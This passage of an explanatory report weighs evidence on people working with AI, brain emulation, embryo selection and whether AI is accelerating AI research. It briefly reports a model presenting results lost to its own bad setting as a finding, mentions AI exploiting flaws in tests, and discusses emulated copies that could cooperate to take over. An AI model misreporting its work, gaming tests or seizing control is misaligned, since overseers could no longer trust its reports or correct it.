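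The last two rows of the table explain most of this. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. People could apparently tell when to trust the AI only when they were better than it at the task. As AI improves, more kinds of work should move from the third row to the fourth.

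One reason for caution is that most of the experiments asked people to make decisions, often with the help of a simple classifier, and only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creating something. Teams did better on creative tasks (+0.19), but there was too little data to rule out no effect. Another reason is that comparing a team with whichever member did better is slightly unfair to the team, because that member may have come out ahead by luck.

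Experiments with language models found similar problems. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 members of the public to work out what might be wrong with a patient in a written scenario. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, and did no better than people using whatever they normally would at home. Participants often left out details or failed to pick the right answer from those the model suggested.

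The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that found the opposite. Across more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, mixed groups of people and models were more accurate than either doctors or AI alone. The results probably differ because of how the answers were combined. Goh's doctors decided whether to accept the AI's advice, but in this study each person and model answered separately and the researchers pooled the answers. Doctors and models tended to make different mistakes, which cancelled out.

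Pooling human and AI judgements also stops helping once the AI is accurate enough. Suppose that two doctors and an AI system answer the same yes-or-no question, and that their errors are independent. Each doctor is right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. If both disagree with the AI, their combined odds are 16 to 1, so the group should side with them only if the AI's accuracy is below 16/17, or about 94%. For three doctors who agree, the threshold rises to 64/65, or about 98.5%. Adding people therefore keeps human judgement useful for longer as AI improves, but it requires more doctors per patient. Real doctors share some of their mistakes, which lowers these thresholds.

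All three medical experiments used models several generations older than those of late 2026, so the accuracy figures are out of date and doctors' votes are probably worth less now. A newer model could ask the patient better questions, which would help with the failure Bean found but would also make it easier to do without the doctor.

### Developers who felt faster

METR's best-known experiment, from 2025, shows how badly people can judge whether AI is helping them. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects, and randomly decided for each of 246 tasks whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. The experiment compares people with AI and people without it, so it can't show whether people working with AI keep an advantage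 over AI alone.

This result applied to early-2025 tools and to people who already knew their code extremely well, though many took it as evidence that AI didn't help with serious programming. Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and it published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the original group now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both estimates were also consistent with no effect.

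In the repeat, between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Those were presumably the tasks on which AI helped most, so METR thought the true speed-up was larger than it had measured. An experiment like this gets harder to run as AI gets more useful, because fewer people will agree to be in the group without it. Comparing AI alone with AI and a person together avoids that difficulty, and would also answer the question about augmentation.

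### Nine tasks out of ten

The arithmetic behind Gwern's case for removing the human check also gives economists a reason to expect people to stay valuable for a while. If a job needs ten one-hour tasks and AI does nine of them instantly, the worker is at most ten times as fast. If AI does m of n equal tasks, the speed-up is at most n/(n − m).

| Tasks that AI does | Hours left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
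| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | No limit from human time |

Automating the first five tasks doubles the worker's speed, and so does automating the ninth by itself. An hour of human work completes a tenth of a job at the start and a whole job when only one task is left. Once AI learns the tenth task, that hour is worth nothing to the employer. Because the value of human work rises until just before the end, its rise is poor evidence that people will still be needed.

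The same thing happens with quality. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring theory, named after the small part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If a product needs ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole succeeds 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. A worker who improves one step from 90% to 95% raises the total by about 2 percentage points. If AI performs the other nine steps with 99.9% reliability, the same improvement adds about 5 points, so better AI makes careful people more valuable as long as some step still needs them.

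Workers don't necessarily benefit when AI makes them more productive. Suppose AI lets each analyst write ten times as many reports. A firm still needs all its analysts if customers want ten times as many reports, but only one in ten if demand doesn't change. AI can therefore complement the analysts who remain while replacing the rest.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions. Anthropic estimated that full use of existing AI could handle 27% to 52% of researchers' hours on a new study, with a median of 38%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). Under the formula above, automating 38% of the hours could speed up research by a factor of at most 1.6, or about 2.1 if AI handles 52%. Anthropic's estimates for the fields that gain most are close to the higher figure, at 2.02 times the output in statistics and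 1.96 times in computer science. Automating everything would multiply output by an estimated 16, so most of the potential gain comes from the hours that AI can't yet take over. That estimate must include some limit besides researchers' time, because the formula would otherwise put no ceiling on the gain from full automation. AI research has similar bottlenecks.

### Scientists have more ideas than they can test

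Aiken (2026) cites a survey in which 58% of researchers used AI in their work in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 27% thought they had adequate training in it, and only 22% of American respondents expected it to improve the quality of their work. Usage figures are weak evidence of what people or AI do better, since people also adopt tools under pressure to publish more.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, a list of over 2,600 specialized scientific models and a survey of 637 British and American scientists. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 40-hour week, that would be nearly a fifth more work. But this is the scientists' own estimate, and the programmers METR studied thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

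The survey also found that 41% of the scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, against 25% whose backlog was shrinking. If a laboratory can test five ideas a month and its AI now suggests twenty, the backlog grows by fifteen a month, and the number of discoveries doesn't change unless someone gets better at choosing which five to test. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) points out how little AI has helped with lab work so far. Google DeepMind expects the problem to grow, and its *Conjecture Machines* (2026) considers how science could validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

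In Licklider's division of labor, people formed hypotheses and machines tested them. That division has partly reversed. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examines over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT. Scientists exploring a research direction often ask the AI what to investigate, but when they develop a specific question, they usually supply the idea themselves and ask the AI to criticize or refine it. They ask for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of its answers, and do so more often when the request takes more expertise.

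This evidence supports a continuing role for people, but not all of it is evidence of human ability. A backlog of laboratory work means that laboratories are short of staff, equipment and time. Cells take days to grow whether or not people are involved, and robots could take over much of the handling. Choosing which idea to test takes judgement, however, and a scientist who chooses well adds something to what the AI produced. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) quotes Codreanu as saying that discovery is limited by tasks that AI "may not yet be very good at". The word "yet" leaves open whether the scientists who do these tasks are partners or Licklider's semi-automatic operators.

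### Where the best models still need an editor

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Staff graded the results by hand, using the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the criteria. This doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the job, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission, and the criteria the models met may have been the easy ones.

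Some failures came from poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person who noticed would have fixed the setting and rerun the experiment.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and none reached the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models were as good as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness when a model has to check its own work.

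Hong compared AI with people, not with people using AI. But an Epoch employee can correct the model's draft, so the two together should beat the model alone on these tasks for now. The comparison is therefore the best recent evidence that people still contribute, though it comes from one small research organization whose staff set the standard. The gap may not last long. If the October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model went from 65% to 82% between them. Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Dropping tasks that AI has mastered is sensible, but people will then do better than AI on the remaining tasks even as their share of the work shrinks.

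Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, reaches a similar view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He calls the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs, of which computer tasks are only a part. By the ten-task arithmetic, a model could fully meet the definition and still leave most workers with something to do.

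### People who stay for other reasons

In some jobs, a person would remain even if everyone knew that the AI did better alone. In Utah's acne pilot, doctors must approve the first prescriptions even if they never find an error, because the state doesn't yet trust the system. Data can remove that barrier. Liability is harder to resolve, because a harmed patient needs someone to hold responsible, and better accuracy doesn't settle who that should be.

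People can also keep jobs because others prefer a human to do them. Chess fans still follow grandmasters whom a free program could beat, because they want to watch people play. Some patients will want to hear bad news from a person, and some defendants will want a human judge, even if an AI would make fewer errors.

A legal requirement for human involvement can be worth having even when the person usually adds no accuracy, for instance because they can stop a system that goes badly wrong. But if doctors must approve each diagnosis and they override the AI too often, as people did in the experiment on fake reviews, patients get worse care than they would from the AI alone. Jobs that depend on law or preference could still employ many people and support a large market for augmentation. They would not make people with AI more capable than AI alone, so they aren't evidence against a forecast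 that agents will supply nearly all the capability that matters.

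## Can brain emulation or human enhancement change the course of AI?

People who work with AI lose their advantage partly because the AI keeps improving and their brains don't. Whole brain emulation and human enhancement would remove that limit, though today's lists of routes to superintelligence mostly leave them out. The owners of an emulation could also copy it and perhaps run it faster than a living brain. Few researchers expect either technology to overtake AI, but both could affect how AI develops by contributing ideas to AI research or producing more capable minds to oversee it.

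### A by-product that arrives first

To emulate a brain, engineers need a scan that shows which neurons connect and how strongly, the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change with experience, and a computer powerful enough to run the emulation. In an artificial neural network, the scan would correspond to the trained weights and the rules to the program that uses and updates them.

Neuromorphic AI needs only some of the brain's rules, or a rough version of them, and no particular person's wiring. A team halfway to an emulation may therefore already know enough to build neuromorphic AI. Because of this technology coupling, Bostrom expected neuromorphic AI to come first. In his essay, he expected even the first emulations to be crude, each a "distorted human-ish mind" instead of a faithful copy of someone.

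Other people see the same link as a reason to fund emulation research. The Allen Institute suggests that emulation may lead to AI that borrows from the brain, learns more efficiently and uses less energy. Those would be real improvements, since a child learns to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs. They would also make AI more powerful without necessarily making it easier to control.

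### Facing the danger twice

*Superintelligence 27*, part of the online study guide to Bostrom's book, summarizes three reasons he considered for thinking emulations would be safer than AI, and his doubts about each. First, we know how people behave, but not how an emulation would behave after someone had modified it. Second, emulations might inherit human values, but a copy could be accurate enough to do profitable work and still not keep those values, and human values are not always good. Third, emulations might improve more slowly than AI, which would leave more time to respond but make it more likely that several rival powers emerged.

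His larger objection was that emulated researchers would probably go on to build AI more capable than themselves. The world would then go through two dangerous transitions, one to emulations and another to AI, instead of the single transition it would face if AI came first.

The second transition could be milder than a direct jump to AI. The emulations would already be fast and numerous, so new AI would have less of an advantage over them than over us. They might also be smarter than living people, and the group leading in emulation might be far enough ahead to develop AI without a race. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on total risk was unclear. The case for promoting emulation is stronger for someone who doubts that ordinary people can learn to control AI, worries less about neuromorphic AI, and expects emulation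 and AI to arrive at about the same time anyway.

Salamon is more hopeful in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. She agrees that a world of emulations would be unstable, because emulated researchers could design AI faster than human ones, but she thinks passing through that world would probably improve the odds of creating safe AGI.

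She argues that emulation could give researchers much more time to make AI safe. The United States led by about four years in building the atomic bomb. If the leader in an AI race had the same lead and ran emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 years of working time before anyone caught up. Faster computers would also speed up the emulations, so the computers on which they tested AI would never seem to them to get faster. A laboratory could restore an emulated researcher from a saved copy and test how they behaved in different situations.

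Salamon acknowledges that the same abilities could be dangerous. A dictator could reset emulated workers to the moment they were most loyal, and copies of a single person could cooperate well enough to take over. She is least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first, because better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would speed up brain-like AI too.

The 4,000 years depend almost entirely on the thousandfold speed. A 2026 memo on whether emulation will matter for the AI transition estimates that early emulations could run at up to about five times human speed. Speed is limited because the simulation has to update every neuron each tenth of a millisecond, and thousands of chips must exchange results before the next update. At five times human speed, a four-year lead gives 20 years of working time. A seven-month lead, the recent average for American models over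 Chinese ones, would give about three years. That would still be valuable, but it is much less than the 4,000 years in Salamon's argument.

### Eth's map of shared technologies

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) works out which technologies each path depends on. He compares emulation and neuromorphic AI with AI that programmers build from the ground up, in which he includes machine learning.

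| Technology | AI from the ground up | Neuromorphic AI | Whole brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Needed | Needed | Needed, probably in larger amounts |
| AI research | Needed | Helps neuroscience | Helps neuroscience |
| Neuroscience | Not needed | Needed, mainly for principles | Needed, mainly for details |
| Nanoscale neural probes | Not needed | Useful | Probably needed |

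On Eth's map, hardware is the only thing all three paths need, so faster chips do little by themselves to make emulation come first. AI research speeds up the other two paths by improving the analysis of brain data, but neuroscience does not help AI built from the ground up.

Eth thinks safety first falls and then rises as a system becomes more like a human brain. He considers neuromorphic AI the least safe because it is messier than deliberately designed AI and lacks the compassion that a faithful emulation might inherit. He considers emulation relatively safe, partly because psychologists already know something about screening human minds for antisocial tendencies. He also expects the public to prefer that unusually ethical people be emulated first. But he notes that in the economist Robin Hanson's picture of an emulation economy, employers would copy whoever made the most money. Fierce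 competition in such an economy could also lead firms to neglect safety when they built AI.

Eth proposes separating emulation from neuromorphic AI by using nanoscale neural probes, tiny devices that would record what happens inside and between cells in a living brain. A slice of brain tissue under a microscope shows structure but no activity, and Eth doubts that structure is enough, since neurons also communicate through some 200 less common chemicals and do some of their processing inside the cell. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued in a 2008 roadmap that automated slicing, combined with laboratory experiments on neurons, could be enough. Nobody has built the probes Eth proposes, so current plans rely on some version of slicing. But Eth's worry remains, because a slice can't show how a synapse changes over the following day.

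Since probes would also help neuromorphic AI, Eth has to show that they would help emulation more. Suppose that neuromorphic AI would arrive in year 40, emulation in year 42, and AI from the ground up in year 60. If probes bring neuromorphic AI forward by three years and emulation by six, emulation arrives first, in year 36. If AI from the ground up is due in year 20 instead, the same probes don't change which path comes first. If it is due in year 38 and probes speed up emulation by only three years, they do harm, because neuromorphic AI then arrives first, in year 37.

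Eth expected a fairly small gap between neuromorphic AI and emulation, and a larger gap between those two and ordinary AI. That makes the harmful case less likely. Ordinary AI now seems so far ahead that the case in which probes don't change the winner looks the most realistic.

### When would promoting emulation backfire?

An example with invented numbers shows how Bostrom's considerations combine. Suppose that if AI comes first, the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If emulation comes first, its arrival carries a 5% risk, and the later transition to AI carries 12%. The second risk applies only in the 95% of cases without a catastrophe from emulation, so the total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.12, or 16.4%. With these numbers, developing emulation first is safer, even though it adds a second transition.

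Now suppose that an effort to promote emulation might produce neuromorphic AI instead, with a 30% risk. Let q be the chance of that result, given that the effort gets ahead of ordinary AI at all. The total risk is:

16.4% × (1 − q) + 30% × q

This exceeds 20% when q is above 3.6/13.6, or about 26%. An effort with a 70% chance of producing emulation first would therefore make the world more dangerous, even though emulation is the safest outcome.

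| Risk of the second transition | Total if emulation comes first | Promoting emulation backfires if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12.6% | 43% |
| 12% | 16.4% | 26% |
| 15% | 19.3% | 7% |

If the second transition carries a risk above about 15.8%, promoting emulation never reduces the total risk, even if neuromorphic AI poses no danger. The case for emulation therefore depends on how much better emulated researchers would be at making AI safe, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

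The effect is also small if ordinary AI is likely to come first regardless. If the effort has only a 5% chance of getting ahead of ordinary AI, it lowers total risk by 0.05 × 3.6, or 0.18 percentage points, even with q at zero. With q at 100%, it raises the risk by half a percentage point.

### Does emulation research do more harm than good?

One recent critic of emulation research thinks q is close to 100%. The brain's parts and processes differ in how hard they are to measure, so researchers will understand some long before others. Each piece could be useful to AI developers, who have more money and more experience turning ideas into products. On this view, emulation research is harmful until it is nearly complete, and it will probably stall before then.

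A secret project could in theory keep its partial results away from AI companies until it had a whole emulation. The critic replies that a project this large would take many years and probably leak. Researchers could instead use machine learning to fill in what they couldn't measure. But machine learning would settle on whatever worked, which is easier to find than what the human brain does, so the system could become more capable without becoming more human. The critic is somewhat less worried about mapping the brain's wiring, because a map needn't reveal how the brain learns.

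The history of AI offers only limited support. The critic's impression is that few ideas have passed from neuroscience into AI, and the critic suggests this is because neuroscience hasn't got far enough yet. That may be right, but then we can learn little from the absence of past harm. There is at least demand for the ideas. The critic points to Flourish, a company with about $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist has described collecting data to help find the brain's "core algorithm".

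The 2026 memo puts the size of the effect very differently. It estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation research before AGI would speed up AI by about a day and shorten the wait for emulation after AGI by about 0.3 months, or nine days. These rough calculations, made with help from Claude, average over many cases in which the research yields nothing important. The critic is more concerned with the rare case in which it yields an important result. For a typical grant, though, both the harm and the benefit look small.

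### The fly in the video

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly. Millions of people saw the posts.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes linking an existing brain model, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, to an existing model of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals such as the taste of sugar to the model brain, calculates its response and moves the body. A few neurons control actions such as turning and feeding, although a real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from brain to body. Separate software, trained to imitate walking flies,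 produces the leg movements. The team chose by hand how strongly each control neuron affects the body, and the simulated fly can't learn.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that these details sharpened neuroscientists' objections, and that some accused Eon of gross misrepresentation. The criticism of the upload claim seems fair, because viewers can't tell from the video how much of the behaviour comes from the brain model. The demonstration is also a small example of engineers filling gaps with software that works. Carboncopies wants the field to agree on definitions and tests for success before the next such claim.

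In September, Google, the Janelia research campus and their partners released a better map, which covers the central nervous system of a male fly (Januszewski and Jain, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*, 2026). It contains 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked. Researchers can also now compare male and female fly brains connection by connection (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026).

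A brain's activity is harder to record than its wiring. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* reports that nobody has yet recorded the whole brain of any animal at single-cell resolution. It estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost a few hundred million dollars at most and could happen within the decade. The Allen Institute estimates three to eight years for an emulation of a fruit fly or a zebrafish larva. Researchers have modelled a piece of mouse visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, while the whole mouse brain has about 70 million.

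The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers plan to go straight to modeling the human brain, training a model on data that scientists will collect over five years. It also mentions doubts about the plan's usefulness and feasibility. The model would learn to predict brain data, not emulate one person's brain. Eth places a model of a typical brain between emulation, which he considers the safest path, and neuromorphic AI, which he and Bostrom consider the most dangerous. It is unclear whether the Stanford model will be close enough to either for this comparison to matter.

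### What would a human emulation cost?

Max Schons, who led the State of Brain Emulation project, has optimistically estimated that a human brain could be emulated in the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars. His estimate assumes that emulation of a small animal succeeds first, and he allows that the human date could slip by another 20 to 50 years. The estimate also leaves out changes in the connections between neurons. Most current models keep these connections fixed, so they could imitate a person for seconds or minutes but couldn't form a new memory.

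Mapping the brain's wiring alone would be a huge job. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,000 in 1986, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects a cost of about $1 by 2030. At that price, mapping the brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $86 billion. The memo's estimate for scanning a human brain with today's electron microscopes is similar, at about $100 billion. A newer method swells the tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve the connections. It might lower the cost to about $4 billion, but only if the best preparation is combined with much faster microscopes. The scan would still occupy 16,000 machines for a year.

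AI would help most with checking the map. Software traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. In one sample of human cortex, the corrections took experts more than 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. AI that could do the checking reliably would nearly eliminate this bottleneck.

The physical steps would still take time, and the chemistry alone takes weeks. To learn how neurons change, researchers would probably grow them in a dish, and each batch takes one to three months to mature. They would then have to test the whole process on at least one mouse, because scanning destroys the brain and a mistake on a person would be permanent. Even with superintelligent AI to plan the work, this would take about six months at the very best, and probably more than a year, according to the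 memo. AI may change a lot in a year if it is already doing its own research.

The first emulation would also be expensive to run. The memo estimates that it would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, mainly to hold the state of every connection in memory. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. If the emulation ran at five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost $8,000, 40 times what a senior professional might charge. All the AI chips that the memo expects to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations.

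Those prices would fall. If they fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for AI workloads, $8,000 would drop below $200 in under three years. Some of the decline for AI comes from better algorithms, though, which might not help a brain simulation. AI would also get cheaper over the same period, so emulations could cost less than human workers and still cost far more than AI.

The main remaining reason to want a brain emulation is trust. A copy of a person might deserve more trust than an AI system, but only if the copy is very accurate. Common drugs and lack of sleep change mood and memory through small chemical effects, and a small error in the copy's learning rule could do something similar. The copy might seem like the original on the first day but become a different person within a month. Its overseers would need a way to detect such a change before giving it any authority.

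### Embryos and implants

Human enhancement has the same timing problem, for different reasons. In embryo selection, parents using IVF choose among embryos by their genes. In 2014, Shulman and Bostrom calculated that selecting the best of ten embryos could add about 11.5 IQ points if genetic prediction were perfect. The gain is this large because the genetic potential of embryos from the same parents has a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, and the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing from 100 embryos would add about 19 points, which is less than twice the gain from ten.

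Actual genetic predictions are much weaker. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that selecting the best of ten embryos with the genetic scores then available would gain about 2.5 IQ points. Scores have since improved, and AI could improve them further if it had enough genetic data. AI might also help biologists make eggs from stem cells, which would allow the many rounds of selection that Bostrom had in mind. But AI can't shorten childhood, so an embryo chosen in 2027 would become a 25-year-old researcher in the early 2050s, more than 20 years after the AI Futures Project's median date for an automated coder. Even under Cotra's 2020 forecast, with a median around 2050, the first children would have become researchers too late.

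Brain-computer interfaces already exist, but their effect is limited. In a 2023 study by Francis Willett and colleagues, a woman who had lost the ability to speak clearly used an implant to communicate at 62 words a minute. That was a remarkable result for her, but people normally talk at about 160 words a minute, so a healthy person would have gained no speed. AI is already speeding up this path by translating brain signals into words. But faster communication doesn't make anyone think faster. Eth discusses proposals to connect AI directly to the nervous system as an extension of a person, but points out that the person would limit the speed of the pair, so AI on its own would be faster.

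*Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) describes a meeting of about 60 people in Berkeley who looked for ways to speed up emulation and brain-computer interfaces, so that human-aligned minds could exist before or alongside AGI. Several of the projects aimed at cheaper, lower-fidelity emulations, which would need less scanning but would lose some of the accuracy that makes an emulation trustworthy.

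The best reply to all these objections about timing is that AI might not keep its current pace. If governments paused frontier AI for 25 years, selected embryos would have time to grow up, and a human emulation might arrive on Schons's schedule. The memo accepts that emulation could matter during a long pause, but gives only about a 1% chance that both emulations would be useful for safety and countries would agree to wait. The pause would also have to cover neuromorphic AI. A limit on training computation might not do this, because a system that learned as efficiently as a brain could stay under the limit.

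## Do the routes to more capable AI speed each other up?

Brain emulation and embryo selection will probably come too late to contribute much to AI, but the routes within AI research are advancing together and share chips, staff and ideas. Genewein and colleagues think progress on any of their four pathways may boost the others, so that the gains compound. They count a system as superintelligent only if it would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

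### What could slow each pathway

| Pathway | Main uncertainty | Frictions |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up models, data and computing | How much capability extra scale buys | Shortages of money, energy, hardware or good data; a ceiling on today's methods; no good test of general ability above the human level |
| New algorithms | What they will be and what they will need | A new method may prove itself only at great scale, on hardware and software built for the old one; research gets harder |
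| Agent collectives | How large groups of agents behave | More agents need more computing and energy; coordination takes more effort as groups grow |
| Recursive improvement | Whether progress explodes, fades or does something in between | Experiments take time, energy and money; repeated self-training levels off or goes wrong; AI exploits flaws in the tests |

Governments or a public backlash could also slow all four. Only scaling has a historical record that forecasters can extrapolate.

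One possible "ceiling on today's methods" is what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. Models learn from human writing, so they may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones. The researchers suggest that a model trained only on texts from before Newton would be very unlikely to develop general relativity.

Progress on one pathway could remove an obstacle on another. If good text runs out, new algorithms might learn more from less of it, and agents could produce fresh data by acting in simulations. If the abstraction barrier keeps each individual model near human level, a large collective of models might still go well beyond that level. These are the best reasons to expect the pathways to speed each other up, though nobody has yet shown that any of these solutions would be enough.

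Genewein and colleagues also say that the pathways do not block each other. That is true of ideas, which any number of teams can use at once, but less true of chips, because a chip running a collective can't train a larger model at the same time. A shortage of chips or energy would therefore make pathways that otherwise help each other compete for resources. Genewein and colleagues list which use produces more intelligence per chip as an open research question.

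### Where "ten times a year" comes from

The DeepMind forecast of continued rapid progress is based on effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors. Computing per dollar improves 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third:

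1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10 as a conservative estimate. Growing tenfold a year for ten years would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, enough to run more copies of each of today's AI systems than there are people. Without the rounding, the multiplier would be about 32 billion. A newer estimate puts the algorithmic factor at about 6, which would raise the product to 22.5, so that factor is much less certain than the rounding suggests.

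Multiplying the factors assumes that each keeps its full effect whatever happens to the others. Suppose spending stops growing. The product falls to 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year, and growth over five years is about 1,800-fold instead of 180,000-fold. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which the spending also pays for. If flat spending lowers the algorithmic factor from 3 to 2, growth over five years is only 243-fold. A forecaster who extrapolates each trend separately will miss the way a bottleneck in one factor can lower the others.

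Bottlenecks can also appear outside the formula. Large models run on thousands of connected chips, which spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and faster arithmetic doesn't shorten that wait. Even if effective compute grows exponentially, Genewein and colleagues think that AI capability could grow at anything from a linear to an exponential rate.

### From more chips to more researchers

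Measurements show that the supply of computing power is growing and that a given AI system keeps getting cheaper to run, so developers can run many more agents each year.

The value of the extra agents is harder to estimate. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that chipmakers need 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep Moore's law going, because the easy improvements came first. Training that many people took decades. A company with artificial researchers could start 20 copies of each within hours by taking chips from other work. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months without giving them a larger share of its computing.

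This comparison assumes that 18 times as many artificial researchers would achieve as much as 18 times as many human ones, which is doubtful if they are all copies of one model. Genewein and colleagues say that the efficiency gains of today's AI collectives often come from working in parallel rather than from real specialization. Working in parallel helps a team test a hundred unrelated ideas, but it does little when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Researchers have started to measure how a group's results improve with its size but don't yet have a general rule. The agents' experiments also need chips, so 18 times as many agents sharing the same laboratory would spend much of their time waiting to run them.

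### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI can improve AI by writing better code, designing better chips, or producing data that later models learn from, as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero did by playing millions of games against itself. Agents can also divide up the work and use the savings to run more agents. The company's AlphaEvolve system has already found faster ways to multiply matrices, the main operation in neural networks, and improved the layout of circuits on chips. But we can't tell from such examples how much faster the whole field is moving.

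The best evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate of a doubling at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR says it took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work, which partly addresses Salvaggio's concern about who commissioned the assessment.

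METR measured progress with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models have climbed this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A real acceleration seems likely, but "twice as fast" is near the middle of a wide range of estimates and applies to tasks with clear answers.

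The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its speed. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. One of those causes may have been a new algorithm. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. If that is right, one pathway sped up another, but not necessarily because AI did any research.

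Outsiders can't check the 80% because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's word that it saw none.

### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Using the DeepMind growth factors, doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, or 11.25², which is about 127-fold. Hardware and spending still contribute 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75-fold, so better algorithms have to contribute the remaining 34-fold. They normally contribute threefold a year, and 34 is about 3 to the power of 3.2, so algorithms must improve 3.2 times as fast as before.

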